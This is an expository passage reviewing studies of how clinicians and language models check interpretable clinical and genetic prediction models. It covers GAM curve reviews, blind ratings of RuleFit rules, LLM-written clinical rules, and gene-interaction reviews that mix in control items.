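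The study shows that doctors can read most of a curve correctly and still give conflicting verdicts. It cannot show which explanation is right, because question 4 combined several judgements. It would have helped to ask separately whether a curve contradicts medical knowledge and whether it should be removed.

### A second review with criteria agreed in advance

The Münster group later tried a different procedure, which Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, describe. Their new model predicted which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 of its functions together. Before starting, they agreed on four problems to look for, and they recorded these as follows:

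| Problem | Functions |
|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 |
| Reflects how the data were produced | 8 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 |

Some functions had more than one problem. The team flagged 33 functions and removed 18, including all five heat maps. The review took three people four hours, or about three minutes per function.

The team found at least one real fault. Five of the removed curves concerned a blood-clotting test, and the physicians noticed from charts of the data that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The curves reflected the old procedure and would have misled anyone using the model on new patients. A doctor from another hospital might not have noticed the change.

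Deciding which functions to remove was still difficult because most had at least a trace of one of the problems. The team removed a function only if the problem was clear and affected many patients. They thought other reviewers would probably set a different threshold. The team reached each verdict together, so the study has no measure of agreement between reviewers.

The doctors' comments also show two habits that could weaken any expert review. They tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and they trusted the model more when a function was hard to interpret.

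The review did little to improve accuracy. The researchers report that AUC on later patients rose from 0.646 to 0.680, but dropping the heat maps accounts for that gain. A version with all 80 curves and no heat maps had already scored 0.681, so removing the 13 curves left AUC almost unchanged. As with the pneumonia model, this is weak evidence about whether the edits were right.

### What made the graphs hard to read

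In the 2020 study, doctors complained most often about heat maps with only faint differences in colour and about curves on which a small change in the input made the risk jump up and down. Each complaint came up seven times. Doctors also complained about steps too narrow to find with the cursor and odd behaviour at very high or low values.

Some of these problems come from how the developers built the model. By default, the training program divided each input into as many as 256 steps, some of them too narrow to draw. The model also had separate curves for the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, and for the component scores, so a doctor cannot judge any of those curves on its own.

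To keep the graphs simple, the researchers left out confidence intervals and charts of how many patients each part of a curve was based on. The twelve doctors therefore had less information than Caruana and colleagues had for the pneumonia curves. One doctor asked for the patient numbers.

A larger study supports the complaint about jagged curves. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 lay people rate how much mental effort 144 curves required. The number of peaks and valleys explained 86.4% of the variation in the curves' average ratings. The curves had no labels or context, and the study measured how hard they felt to read, so it doesn't show whether people misread jagged curves more often. The participants were also better than average at reading graphs, because the study excluded 26 of its 83 recruits for failing to answer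 all five screening questions about line graphs correctly.

### Smaller models are quicker to review but can be less accurate

A model with p inputs and a function for every pair has

p + p(p − 1)/2

functions. With 34 inputs, that is 34 + 561 = 595. The benchmark that the 2020 study used originally had 714 inputs, which give 255,255 functions. The table uses the later team's rate of three minutes per function to estimate one person's reading time. Its last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a model picks out the minority of patients who die.

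| Model | Functions | Reading time | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 714 inputs, all pairs | 255,255 | about 12,800 hours | 0.872 | 0.533 |
| 34 inputs, all pairs | 595 | 30 hours | 0.852 | 0.468 |
| 34 inputs, 34 pairs | 68 | 3.4 hours | 0.850 | 0.456 |

The largest model was about as accurate as the best neural network on the same task, but nobody could review it. Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from cutting the number of inputs. Dropping 527 heat maps lowered AUC by only 0.002 and saved more than 26 hours. Doctors also found many heat maps hard to judge, so developers who want an expert review should probably cut heat maps first.

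Using fewer inputs does not always reduce accuracy. The readmission model started with 1,423 inputs, and the version with 67 curves did about as well as a black-box model that used all of them. But an automatic procedure chose which curves the reviewers saw. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that it may have discarded important confounders, which the reviewers then could not notice.

### Language models as first readers

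If a language model could read every curve first, experts might only need to check the ones it flagged. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023) tries this on the pneumonia data with OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper's program, TalkToEBM, converts each curve into a list of input ranges, risks and confidence limits. The language model summarises one curve at a time, records anything surprising, and then combines its notes into a ranked list. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) presents the same program as a way for experts to question a model.

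GPT-4 flagged a drop in predicted risk at heart rates of 170 to 200 and another at high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. It suggested sensible causes, such as a shortage of patients or more aggressive treatment. It also flagged impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein. The best-known fault in models trained on these records involves asthma, which was not among the six inputs on GPT-4's final list.

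Lengerich and colleagues, too, missed one of GPT-4's mistakes and marked it as correct. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 converted the age curve's contribution of 0.29 directly into a probability and answered 57.2%. This calculation leaves out the baseline. Adding the 2015 pneumonia model's baseline of −2.20 gives about 13%, which is much closer to the overall death rate.

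The older GPT-3.5 had a worse problem. When the researchers asked it for surprises without giving it a model, it invented five and explained them. The researchers call their results preliminary, and they did not count the faults the language models missed or the flags that were wrong.

Liu and Yang ran a much stricter test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (November 2026). They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke, including two explainable boosting machines, then made three copies of each and planted one fault in every copy. The fault was a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a known risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in risk with no medical basis. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, audited all 32 models three times without knowing which ones had faults. It never saw the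 curves and could only make up patients and request the model's predictions for them. In the same researchers' earlier tests on simulated networks, *Computation, not weight access*, this method had worked about as well as reading a network's internals.

It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits and listed that fault first in 68 of them. However, the faults were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple program written to find those three kinds caught all the faults.

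False alarms were much more common. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check against the models, 60% failed the check. Most of the failures were real but small steps, but 15% of all checked reports described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. Of the 24 audits of models with no planted fault, 21 reported at least one problem. An expert who read only the first item on each list would therefore see nearly every planted fault, but also an alarm for almost every model without one.

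Audits of the explainable boosting machines produced an average of 22.5 reports each, and each model had at most 35 functions to review. If a report took as long to judge as a curve, checking the reports would take about 68 minutes, and reviewing the whole model would take at most 105. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should test each report on the model before a person sees it. This would remove reports of patterns that the model doesn't contain, but a doctor would still have to decide whether the remaining patterns make medical sense.

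GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that were not established risk factors. Only 11% held up in patients who joined the stroke trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Of the relationships that passed a statistical check on the training data, 33% held up, about the same as the 30% for candidates from an ordinary regression analysis. Most of the unfamiliar relationships a language model finds this way are therefore likely to be noise, and a doctor who can think of a medical reason for one should still test it on new patients.

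## Fifteen clinicians rating 126 rules without seeing the data

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) described groups of intensive-care patients to fifteen clinicians, asked how likely each group was to die, and only then compared the answers with the records. The twelve doctors in Münster had instead looked at curves a model had learned and voted on whether to keep them, and their votes agreed no better than chance.

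The records came from a Boston hospital and covered 24,508 cases between 2001 and 2008. The model predicted death in hospital from 17 inputs, such as age, heart rate and the Glasgow Coma Scale.

### How RuleFit turns trees into rules

The rules came from a procedure called RuleFit, which works in four steps:

1. Train many small decision trees by boosting, as in the pneumonia model, but let each tree use several inputs.
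2. Follow every path from the top of a tree to its end and join the conditions along it with "and". One path might give "age at most 73 and coma score at most 13".
3. Record for each patient whether each rule applies (1) or not (0).
4. Fit a logistic regression that gives each rule a weight, with a penalty on the total size of the weights.

The finished model is again a sum:

log-odds of death = c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …

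where each r is 1 or 0 and each c is a weight. The regression in step 4 chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

A larger λ makes the penalty stricter. This kind of penalty, called the lasso, pushes most weights to exactly zero, which removes those rules from the model. Of about 2,000 rules, 126 remained, each with three to five inputs. The resulting model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients who died and on patients who survived) of 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest. RuleFit is still in use, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a way for clinical researchers to get readable rules from a model.

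### What the clinicians did, and how long it took

The fifteen clinicians worked in intensive care or on general hospital wards in San Francisco. After watching a short video, they saw the rules one at a time in random order on a website. For each rule, the screen showed the typical value and range of each input in the rule's group of patients, with the figures for all patients underneath. The clinicians rated how belonging to the group affects a patient's risk of death, using one of five answers: highly decrease, moderately decrease, no effect, moderately increase or highly increase. They did not see how many patients in the group had died.

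All fifteen clinicians finished, taking 41 ± 19 minutes, and received $100 each. They averaged about 20 seconds per rule, with 10 to 29 seconds falling within one standard deviation. Together they spent about 10 person-hours, or just under five person-minutes per rule. The three people who reviewed 85 curves in Münster spent about nine person-minutes on each curve.

Gennatas and colleagues think that rating all 2,000 rules might have produced a better model. At the same pace and rate of pay, this would take each clinician almost 11 hours, or about 163 hours for the whole group, and raise the cost from $1,500 to about $24,000. These estimates are probably low, since few people can keep making a decision every 20 seconds for 11 hours. Rating the 24,508 cases individually at that speed would take each clinician about 133 hours.

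### The rank difference

A rating of "moderately increase" cannot be compared directly with a death rate of 15%, so the researchers compared orderings. They ranked the 126 rules from lowest to highest risk twice, once by the share of patients who had died and once by the clinicians' average rating:

rank difference = rank by observed deaths − rank by clinicians' ratings

A negative number means that the clinicians saw more danger than the records did. (The paper also prints the formula with the terms reversed, but its results follow this version.)

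One rule described patients with a coma score of 8 or less, a heart rate of at least 93, healthy kidney results and fairly good oxygen levels. Its rank difference was −43. The paper doesn't give the two ranks, but the difference would be −43 if, for example, the clinicians ranked the group 110th out of 126 and it ranked 67th in the records. A clinician would consider a patient with such a low coma score deeply unconscious and in serious danger, but the patients in the records died much less often than that would suggest.

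The two orderings matched overall. When the researchers divided the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ratings, the average death rate rose from each group to the next.

If all fifteen clinicians overestimated every group's risk by the same amount, the ranks would not reveal the error because the ordering would not change. A large difference in rank can also be medically trivial. If 40 rules all had death rates between 11% and 13%, a tiny change in risk could move a rule 40 places.

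### Two faults in the records

The researchers investigated the twelve most disputed rules, six in each direction.

| Patients described | Rules | Clinicians' estimate compared with the records | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low coma score, fast pulse | 1 | Higher | Miscoded coma scores |
| Reduced coma score, slower pulse | 3 | Higher | Clinicians saw more risk than the data support |
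| Over about 74, alert, healthy kidneys | 2 | Higher | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| High urea or bilirubin in the blood | 4 | Lower | Clinicians underestimated these tests |
| High oxygen ratio | 2 | Lower | Missing values and breathing tubes |

The rule with the difference of −43 led the researchers to the first fault. Staff cannot properly test the responses of an intubated patient, who has a breathing tube in the windpipe, and the database gave such patients the lowest possible coma score. Its maintainers confirmed this when the researchers asked. In a newer release of the data that also recorded intubation, patients with coma scores below 8 had a death rate of 28% if they were not intubated (1,236 patients) and 19% if they were (6,493 patients). Pooling the two groups gives a rate of about 20%, which makes deep unconsciousness look less dangerous than it is.

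More than ten thousand publications had cited the database by the end of 2018. Gennatas and colleagues found little discussion of the miscoding in the literature, apart from a brief mention by the maintainers.

The second fault involved the oxygen ratio, the lung measure whose filled-in values had distorted a risk curve for Chang and colleagues. A high ratio means the lungs are working well, so the clinicians rated patients with high ratios as safer than the records showed them to be. But 54% of patients had no measurement, and filling the gaps with the average gave them all a ratio of 332.6. The cut-offs in the two disputed rules were just above that, at about 337 and 342, so the rules mostly picked out patients with a real measurement. About 60% of measured patients were intubated, compared with 6% of the others. The model had therefore learned to associate a high ratio with being on a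 ventilator.

The death rates support this account. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 4.6% of those without a breathing tube died, as the clinicians would expect, compared with 13% of those with one. About 60% of the group had a tube, so the combined rate should be about 9.6% (0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 4.6), close to the 10% recorded for one of the two rules.

The researchers could tell from the clinicians' ratings which rules to investigate, but not what was wrong. Gennatas and colleagues credit Caruana and Tan with pointing out the problem with the filled-in values.

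### Where the clinicians seemed to be wrong

The paper traces only three of the twelve disputed rules to faults in the data. For four others, the medical literature supports the records over the clinicians' ratings. High levels of urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove, and bilirubin, which the liver clears, are known to accompany a higher risk of death, and the clinicians underestimated this risk.

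The two rules about age are harder to judge. They describe alert patients with healthy kidneys and a typical age of about 81, whom the clinicians rated as far more likely to die than the records showed. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that clinicians overestimate the danger of old age when nothing else is seriously wrong. However, the typical oxygen ratio on the screen for both rules was 332.6, the value filled in for missing measurements. Many of these patients had probably never had the measurement, which suggests that few were on a ventilator. The clinicians had no way of knowing this, and it may partly explain the low death rate.

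The same could be true of the three rules about patients with a reduced coma score and a slower pulse. They show the same typical oxygen ratio, and they cover the low coma scores that the database gave to intubated patients. Data faults may therefore explain more than three of the twelve disagreements, though the paper reports no test of this.

A rank difference cannot show which side is mistaken. To find out, the researchers needed evidence from outside the ratings, such as the maintainers' reply or the newer records. They also could not count the faults they missed. If clinicians share a mistaken belief that the data support, the rank difference will be close to zero and nobody will investigate.

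### Dropping the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues then removed rules from the model, starting with the most disputed, and tested each version on three sets of records:

- **Held-out patients from the original data.** The model got worse with every removal. The lasso had chosen the rules because they fitted these records, faults included.
- **The same patients after the database was rebuilt.** The rebuild had changed many values, including the distribution of heart rates. Removing the most disputed rules improved the model.
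- **New patients from 2008 to 2012.** Removing the most disputed rules helped here too.

After improving, performance on the changed and later records fell again when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement remained, because the model had become too simple.

This is better evidence for expert review than the edited curves in the pneumonia and readmission models. A developer who tested the reduced model only on patients from the original data would conclude that the clinicians had made it worse. The benefit appeared when the data changed and the accidental patterns no longer held. Models limited to the less disputed rules also levelled off at about 400 training patients instead of 800, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on the rebuilt data.

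All the patients came from one hospital. A developer would also need to choose how many rules to drop, using records that differ from the training data and are not part of the final test. This study had no such records.

A gentler version keeps every rule but shrinks the weights of disputed ones. In its simplest form, the extra penalty on a rule is

|rank difference| / standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings

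so a disagreement with the data counts for more when the clinicians agree with one another. This version produced similar results.

### Why ask before showing the answer?

Someone who sees a model's answer first can usually think of a reason for it. The doctors in the second Münster review tended to explain curves this way, without clear evidence. If the San Francisco clinicians had been told that patients with good oxygen ratios were dying more often than expected, some might have explained it by saying that doctors give extra oxygen to the sickest patients. That would have sounded sensible, and the missing values might have gone unnoticed. Because the clinicians chose ratings such as "moderately decrease" before seeing the results, they could not adjust their expectations to fit them.

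Blind ratings also expose careless reviewing, because a reviewer who clicks "no effect" for all 126 rules produces no ranking. When reviewers are asked to approve curves instead, one who approves every curve without reading it looks the same as an expert who is easily satisfied.

The question is also simpler than the one asked in Münster. The clinicians only estimated risk, and the researchers decided what to do about disagreements. Averaging fifteen ratings reduces the effect of any one person's opinion, although the paper gives no overall measure of agreement to compare with the Münster figure.

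The study had no comparison group that saw the death rates first, so it did not measure how much the blinding helped. The clinicians also estimated how often a group of patients dies, whereas the model uses a rule's weight. That weight can be negative even for high-risk patients if other rules have already raised their predicted risk too far. Agreement on the death rate therefore shows that a pattern in the data makes medical sense, but not that the model uses it sensibly.

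### A repeat in children's intensive care

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used the method to predict when children could safely come off a ventilator. RuleFit kept 46 rules, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated them in a median of 19.9 minutes, or 26 seconds per rule, so the pace of the first study seems typical.

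The ratings revealed no major fault in the data. Removing the three most disputed rules raised AUC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, a gain the researchers consider too small to matter to patients. At the original hospital, AUC fell by 0.003, which could be chance. Removing ten or eleven rules did not clearly raise AUC at the second hospital and lowered it at the original hospital.

The most disputed rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The model ranked their chance of coming off it successfully lowest of 46 (1st), while the clinicians ranked it 43rd. Dividing the rank difference of −42 by the standard deviation of the ratings, 0.65, gives about −65, by far the most extreme score in the study.

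Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the rule. They may have pictured children whom doctors already considered ready to come off the ventilator after 12 hours, but the rule covered any child still on one at that point. The model's figure was also unreliable. Among the children it covered, none in the training data came off successfully within the next 12 hours, compared with 20% of later patients at the same hospital and 40% at the second hospital.

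### When experts can veto only inaccurate rules

In a newer intensive-care study, *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) cite the method but ask experts for approval instead. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest that warns of dangerous drops in blood pressure or oxygen, then used the lasso to reduce them to 389. Three experts scored each rule from 1 (poor alignment with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong consistency with clinical practice). The team discarded rules that averaged 1 and were also among the least accurate third.

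That second condition limits what the experts can achieve, because a rule that all three considered medically wrong would stay in the model if it predicted well. The asthma rule in the pneumonia records was that kind of rule. The condition also cannot explain all the removals, since a third of 389 is about 130 and 209 rules were removed. Some of the others were removed because they had the same vital sign rising and falling at once.

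Fifteen experts then revised the remaining 180 rules after looking at the patients who had triggered them. On records from another hospital, the final system had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the best version of the original random forest. F1 combines the share of events caught with the share of alarms that were right. The team also readjusted the rules' thresholds after the experts' changes, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the experts.

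### Rules written by language models

Language models can now write clinical rules, which could give experts far more to review. Three studies from 2026 used language models this way, but none had clinicians estimate the risk of the patients a rule describes.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) comes closest. In its system, AgentScore, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes rules from summary statistics, and a program rejects those that predict poorly or duplicate others. GPT-5 then checks whether the remaining rules make clinical sense and assembles them into a short checklist with one point per rule. Across eight tasks, the checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression. Because GPT-5 both writes the rules and judges their plausibility, it may accept rules that reflect its own errors.

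Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four of these checklists with ones from an older program, FasterRisk. They judged AgentScore's to be more like clinical guidelines in 85% of comparisons and preferred them for use in practice in 81%. But they had been told to assume that both checklists predicted equally well, so their answers show which format they liked. A false rule in a familiar format could have scored just as highly.

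In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write rules as a short computer program and revise them after seeing which patients the rules got wrong. They report no clinician review, and their automatic checks test whether the code runs, not whether its medical reasoning is right. They also fill in missing numbers with the average, the practice that distorted the oxygen rules in the Boston data.

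One part of Xu and colleagues' system resembles the blind ratings. Before writing any rules, the language model is given only the names of the inputs and a description of the task, and predicts how each input affects the outcome. A separate program calculates how each input relates to the outcome in the data. Xu and colleagues give both results to the language model to help it write better rules. With almost no extra work, they could also compare the two and send the largest disagreements to a clinician.

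Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, show why somebody should read the rules. They gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 records from a well-known set of 303 patients and asked for rules that predict heart disease. GPT-4o's rules were right for 70.5% of test patients, Claude's for 80.3%, and a random forest for 90.2%. They say that the LLMs' rules align with medical intuition, but that nobody formally evaluated their clinical validity.

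Several of the rules are backwards. One of GPT-4o's rules predicts no heart disease for certain patients who get chest pain during exercise, and another does so when an exercise heart trace shows a large dip known as ST depression. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe both findings as signs of coronary artery disease. The most likely explanation is that the outcome labels were reversed, so that 1 meant healthy and 0 meant ill. The published scores support this, because they imply that 33 of the 61 test patients counted as ill when the researchers scored the language models' rules, but 29 when they scored the other models.

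Measuring accuracy on the test patients could not reveal this, because their labels would be reversed too. A cardiologist who rated the groups without seeing the data would probably rank patients with exercise-induced chest pain near the top for risk, although they rank near the bottom in the records. GPT-4o wrote only eight rules, including the default, so at 20 seconds each the review would take less than three minutes.

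## Gene interactions reviewed blind with control items mixed in

A cardiologist can tell that a rule linking chest pain to a healthy heart is backwards because the matter is already settled in cardiology. Experts have much less established knowledge to check against when a model reports something that may be both true and new. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, where they searched for pairs of genes that act together to thicken the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. This thickening raises the risk of heart failure and sudden death.

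Geneticists usually assume that the effects of genetic variants add up. If variant A adds 2 grams to the heart and variant B adds 3, a person with both should have 5 extra grams. When the combined effect differs from the sum, they call it epistasis:

interaction = effect of A and B together − effect of A − effect of B

If people with both variants had 9 extra grams, the interaction would be 4 grams. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers failed to replicate many reported cases of epistasis. Testing every pair is also infeasible, since the 15 million variants in their data form about 112 trillion pairs.

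### How iterative random forests find interactions

The search method comes from *Iterative Random Forests to detect predictive and stable high-order interactions* (2017), by Basu, Kumbier, Brown and Yu. It has five steps:

1. Train a random forest. Each tree learns from a random resample of the records and can choose from only a random selection of inputs at each split.
2. Score each input's importance by how well its splits separate the two outcomes.
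3. Train a new forest in which important inputs are more likely to be available at each split, and repeat this several times.
4. In the last forest, look for inputs that often occur on the same path through a tree. These sets are the candidate interactions.
5. Repeat the search on many resamples of the data and keep the candidates that turn up in more than half of them.

Step 4 relies on how trees combine inputs. A path that tests for variant A and then variant B can make a prediction for people with both that differs from the sum of the separate effects. The search program avoids checking every combination by drawing paths at random and keeping the inputs they have in common.

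The reweighting in step 3 makes a large difference. In data on how fruit-fly embryos switch genes on, five rounds of training produced nine stable three-way interactions, while an ordinary random forest produced none. Basu and colleagues caution that only experiments can show which of these interactions are real biological mechanisms.

Two inputs can also share a path without interacting, because a tree needs to split on both if each has its own effect. Sanchez and Yu (2026) report in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that the version used in the heart study controlled false positives in simulations with purely additive effects.

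### From 15 million variants to three gene pairs

Wang and colleagues used data on 29,661 people from the UK Biobank, a database of health and genetic records from British volunteers. A neural network measured the mass of each person's left ventricle from heart scans, and the researchers divided the mass by body surface area.

They first tried to predict who had been diagnosed with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that thickens the heart. No model did better than chance, so they didn't interpret any of them and switched to predicting heart mass. To simplify the problem, they kept the 1,405 variants with the strongest individual links to heart mass and compared only the people with the heaviest and lightest hearts. The resulting forest classified about 55% of people correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This was slightly better than most of the alternatives, but patterns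 drawn from such a weak model could easily be noise.

The researchers therefore added more checks. Neighbouring variants are highly correlated, and the forest's choice between them was unstable, so they grouped variants by gene region. For each person and each pair of regions, they calculated

score = trees whose path for that person uses a variant from both regions / all trees

They then tested whether scores differed between people with heavy and light hearts. A pair had to pass this test under three definitions of "heavy" and "light": the top and bottom 15%, 20% and 25%.

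Three pairs passed: CCDC141 with IGF1R, CCDC141 with TTN, and CCDC141 with a region near TNKS. The 1,405 variants form 986,310 possible pairs, and the algorithm had filtered out nearly all of them before an expert saw any.

### Two cardiologists choose between three lists

Tang's slides about the project, *Towards reliable experimental recommendations of gene-gene interactions*, describe a "red-herring test" for the team's heart specialists. They received three lists of genes and interactions: the model's top-ranked ones, some from the middle of its ranking and some chosen at random. Sanchez and Yu describe the review as blinded. The two reviewers, Chad Weldy and Euan Ashley, chose the top-ranked list.

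The reviewers did not rate each interaction. Tang gives no list lengths, reviewing time or measure of agreement, so the result amounts to two choices among three lists. By guessing, both reviewers would have picked the top list one time in nine if they chose independently, or one time in three if they chose jointly.

Mixing the items would have provided much stronger evidence. Suppose one reviewer receives 10 top-ranked and 10 random interactions in shuffled order and has to pick out the 10 that came from the model. A reviewer who guessed would get at least 8 right about 1.2% of the time. The answers would also show which individual interactions looked doubtful, which choosing a whole list does not.

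The two cardiologists may also have chosen that list because they recognised its genes, without having any view on whether the genes interact. According to Tang, TTN and IGF1R are well known to affect cell size, and researchers had already linked CCDC141 to the heart. A harder control would keep the same genes and shuffle the pairings, so that reviewers could score well only if they knew something about the pairs.

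### What control items add to an approval rate

Control items show how often a reviewer approves things that the model did not recommend. Suppose two reviewers each judge 20 top-ranked and 20 random interactions, again with invented numbers:

| | Top-ranked approved | Random approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Reviewer 2 | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The first reviewer approves almost everything, so the 90% approval rate is very weak evidence about the model. Without the controls, it would seem to be strong support. The second reviewer is six times as likely to approve a top-ranked interaction as a random one, which makes those 12 approvals meaningful evidence.

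Random controls do not depend on anyone's medical opinion, unlike the contradictory functions in the Münster study. One weakness is that a random pair of genes might really interact, but true interactions should be rare enough for this to matter little.

Random controls can also be too easy for a reviewer to reject, because most genes have no obvious connection with the heart. The mid-ranked list is a better test of judgement because its genes must have passed the same initial filter for a link with heart mass. But for the same reason, more of its interactions may be real, so approving one is not necessarily a mistake.

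A reviewer who rejects all of 10 random control items could still have a false-approval rate as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence limit. To bring that limit below 5%, the reviewer would have to reject all of about 60 controls. At the pace of the San Francisco clinicians who rated rules blind, 60 controls would add 20 minutes per reviewer, though a gene pair probably takes longer to judge than a description of a patient group.

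### Silencing the genes in heart cells

To test the interactions, Wang and colleagues grew heart muscle cells from stem cells. Some carried a mutation that causes hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, which makes the cells abnormally large. The researchers silenced CCDC141, IGF1R and TTN one at a time, and then CCDC141 together with each of the other two. They filmed the cells flowing through a narrow channel and compared their sizes with those of cells treated with scrambled RNA, which targets none of these genes.

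| Genes silenced | Median size, healthy cells | Median size, diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| IGF1R | −6.6% | −5.3% |
| CCDC141 | No clear change | −3.2% |
| Both | −9.3% | −8.5% |

In healthy cells, silencing CCDC141 alone had no effect, but silencing it together with IGF1R reduced the median by 2.7 percentage points more than silencing IGF1R alone, which looks like an interaction. In diseased cells, the reductions from silencing each gene separately add up to exactly 8.5%, the same as the reduction from silencing both. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction in both kinds of cell, but the medians show it only in the healthy ones.

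The largest cells provide better evidence for an interaction in the diseased group. Tang's (2023) dissertation, *Statistical Machine Learning for Reliable Hypothesis Generation in Biomedical Problems*, covers the same project and reports that silencing both genes lowered the 90th percentile of diseased cells' size by 14.4%. Silencing either gene alone did not have as marked an extra effect on large cells.

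The experiment used scrambled RNA to control for the effects of the procedure itself, but unlike the review, it included no mid-ranked or random gene pairs for comparison. With roughly 13,000 to 52,000 cells in each condition, even a tiny departure from additivity would be statistically significant, so other pairs might have passed the same test. The results support these two interactions but don't show that the algorithm's top-ranked pairs interact more often than others.

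### The TRUST tiers

Sanchez and Yu use this study as a leading example in TRUST, their proposed five-tier system for grading methods that explain models. Each tier requires stronger outside evidence than the last. The last column of the table compares Sanchez and Yu's grades with the evidence.

| Tier | What it asks for | Sanchez and Yu's grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | An accurate model and a faithful, useful explanation | Robust | The heart model was right about 55% of the time |
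| 2. Expert grounding | Efficient review by independent experts | Partial | Blinded review with controls, but by members of the team |
| 3. Shared understanding | Stable output that means the same to everyone | Robust | Many stability checks, but no cited test of whether readers agree |
| 4. Transfer | Success on dozens of varied tasks | Partial | Three biological problems, plus simulations |
| 5. Prospective validation | New predictions that later tests confirm | Robust | Laboratory tests of two interactions and three genes |

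The second tier, expert review, requires independent and trusted reviewers. Sanchez and Yu recommend blinding and negative controls to keep reviewers from accepting an explanation merely because it sounds plausible. Explanations should use a format the experts already know, such as an equation or a logical rule, so that they can concentrate on the content. A method should still be able to present an insight that challenges accepted ideas.

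Third, the review must fit the time experts have. Developers can select cases near the model's decision boundary or in high-risk groups, and cluster similar patterns so experts judge each kind once. Sanchez and Yu would also allow specialised AI systems to do some of the checking, provided someone has tested them for safety and trustworthiness.

The heart study meets some of these requirements. It used blinding and controls, and its short list of gene pairs was easy to read. But the reviewers, Weldy and Ashley, were not independent. Both co-authored the study, and Stanford Medicine (2026) describes Ashley as leading the work with Yu. Blinding hid which list was which, but the reviewers still knew what the team was looking for. Sanchez and Yu attribute the "Partial" grade to the difficulty of reviewing very large numbers of candidates and do not mention the reviewers' lack of independence.

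Yu helped develop iterative random forests, and Sanchez and Yu say that work on the method inspired the framework's principles. The method's good results are therefore unsurprising. The three comparison methods also come from papers that Yu co-wrote, so TRUST still needs to be tested on methods from other groups. The criteria may still be sound, and the second tier is a useful checklist for the reviews in Münster and San Francisco too.

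### New patterns need experiments

The fifth-tier grade is based partly on the fruit-fly study, where 80% of 20 pairwise interactions matched previously published experiments. This is good evidence that the method can recover known biology, but it is not prospective validation, because the experiments came first. The other four interactions could be errors or discoveries, and we can't tell which from the literature. A method that found nothing new could get a perfect score if developers judged methods only by such matches.

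The literature gave little support for interactions between the heart genes. Tang's team searched two databases and found no reported interactions between the proteins of CCDC141, IGF1R and TTN. CCDC141 and TTN are adjacent on the genome, and earlier researchers had assumed that CCDC141 affected the heart through TTN. An expert who relied on published work could reasonably have doubted that these two genes interact.

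Tissue from 313 human hearts provided further support for an interaction between CCDC141 and TTN, whose activity was strongly linked, but the same analysis did not single out the model's top-ranked pair, CCDC141 and IGF1R. The researchers had no second large group with both heart scans and genetic data in which to repeat the search, and everyone in the first group was White British.

Sanchez and Yu count four of five laboratory tests as successful but don't say which one failed. The team never silenced the third pair, CCDC141 and the region near TNKS. That region lies between two genes, so it is less obvious what to silence, and it mattered in the model only in combination with CCDC141. Tang says the team used expert knowledge as well as the model's ranking to decide what to test. Choosing tests this way saves laboratory time but can leave the least familiar patterns untested.

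## Decision trees, regressions and neural networks compared on the same tasks

Each expert review so far covered one kind of model, so none shows whether the experts would have found another kind easier to check. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had the same people do the same two tasks with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The 1,000 participants were online workers with at least a high-school education, and each earned $3.50. The researchers analysed the 930 who said they had fully tried to find the correct answers and who passed a simple addition test.

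### Running a model by hand

In the first task, participants received input values and worked out whether the model would answer yes or no. For the decision tree, they followed a flowchart. For logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight, adding up the products and converting the total into a number between 0 and 1. For the neural network, they filled in a series of similar worksheets, one for each unit.

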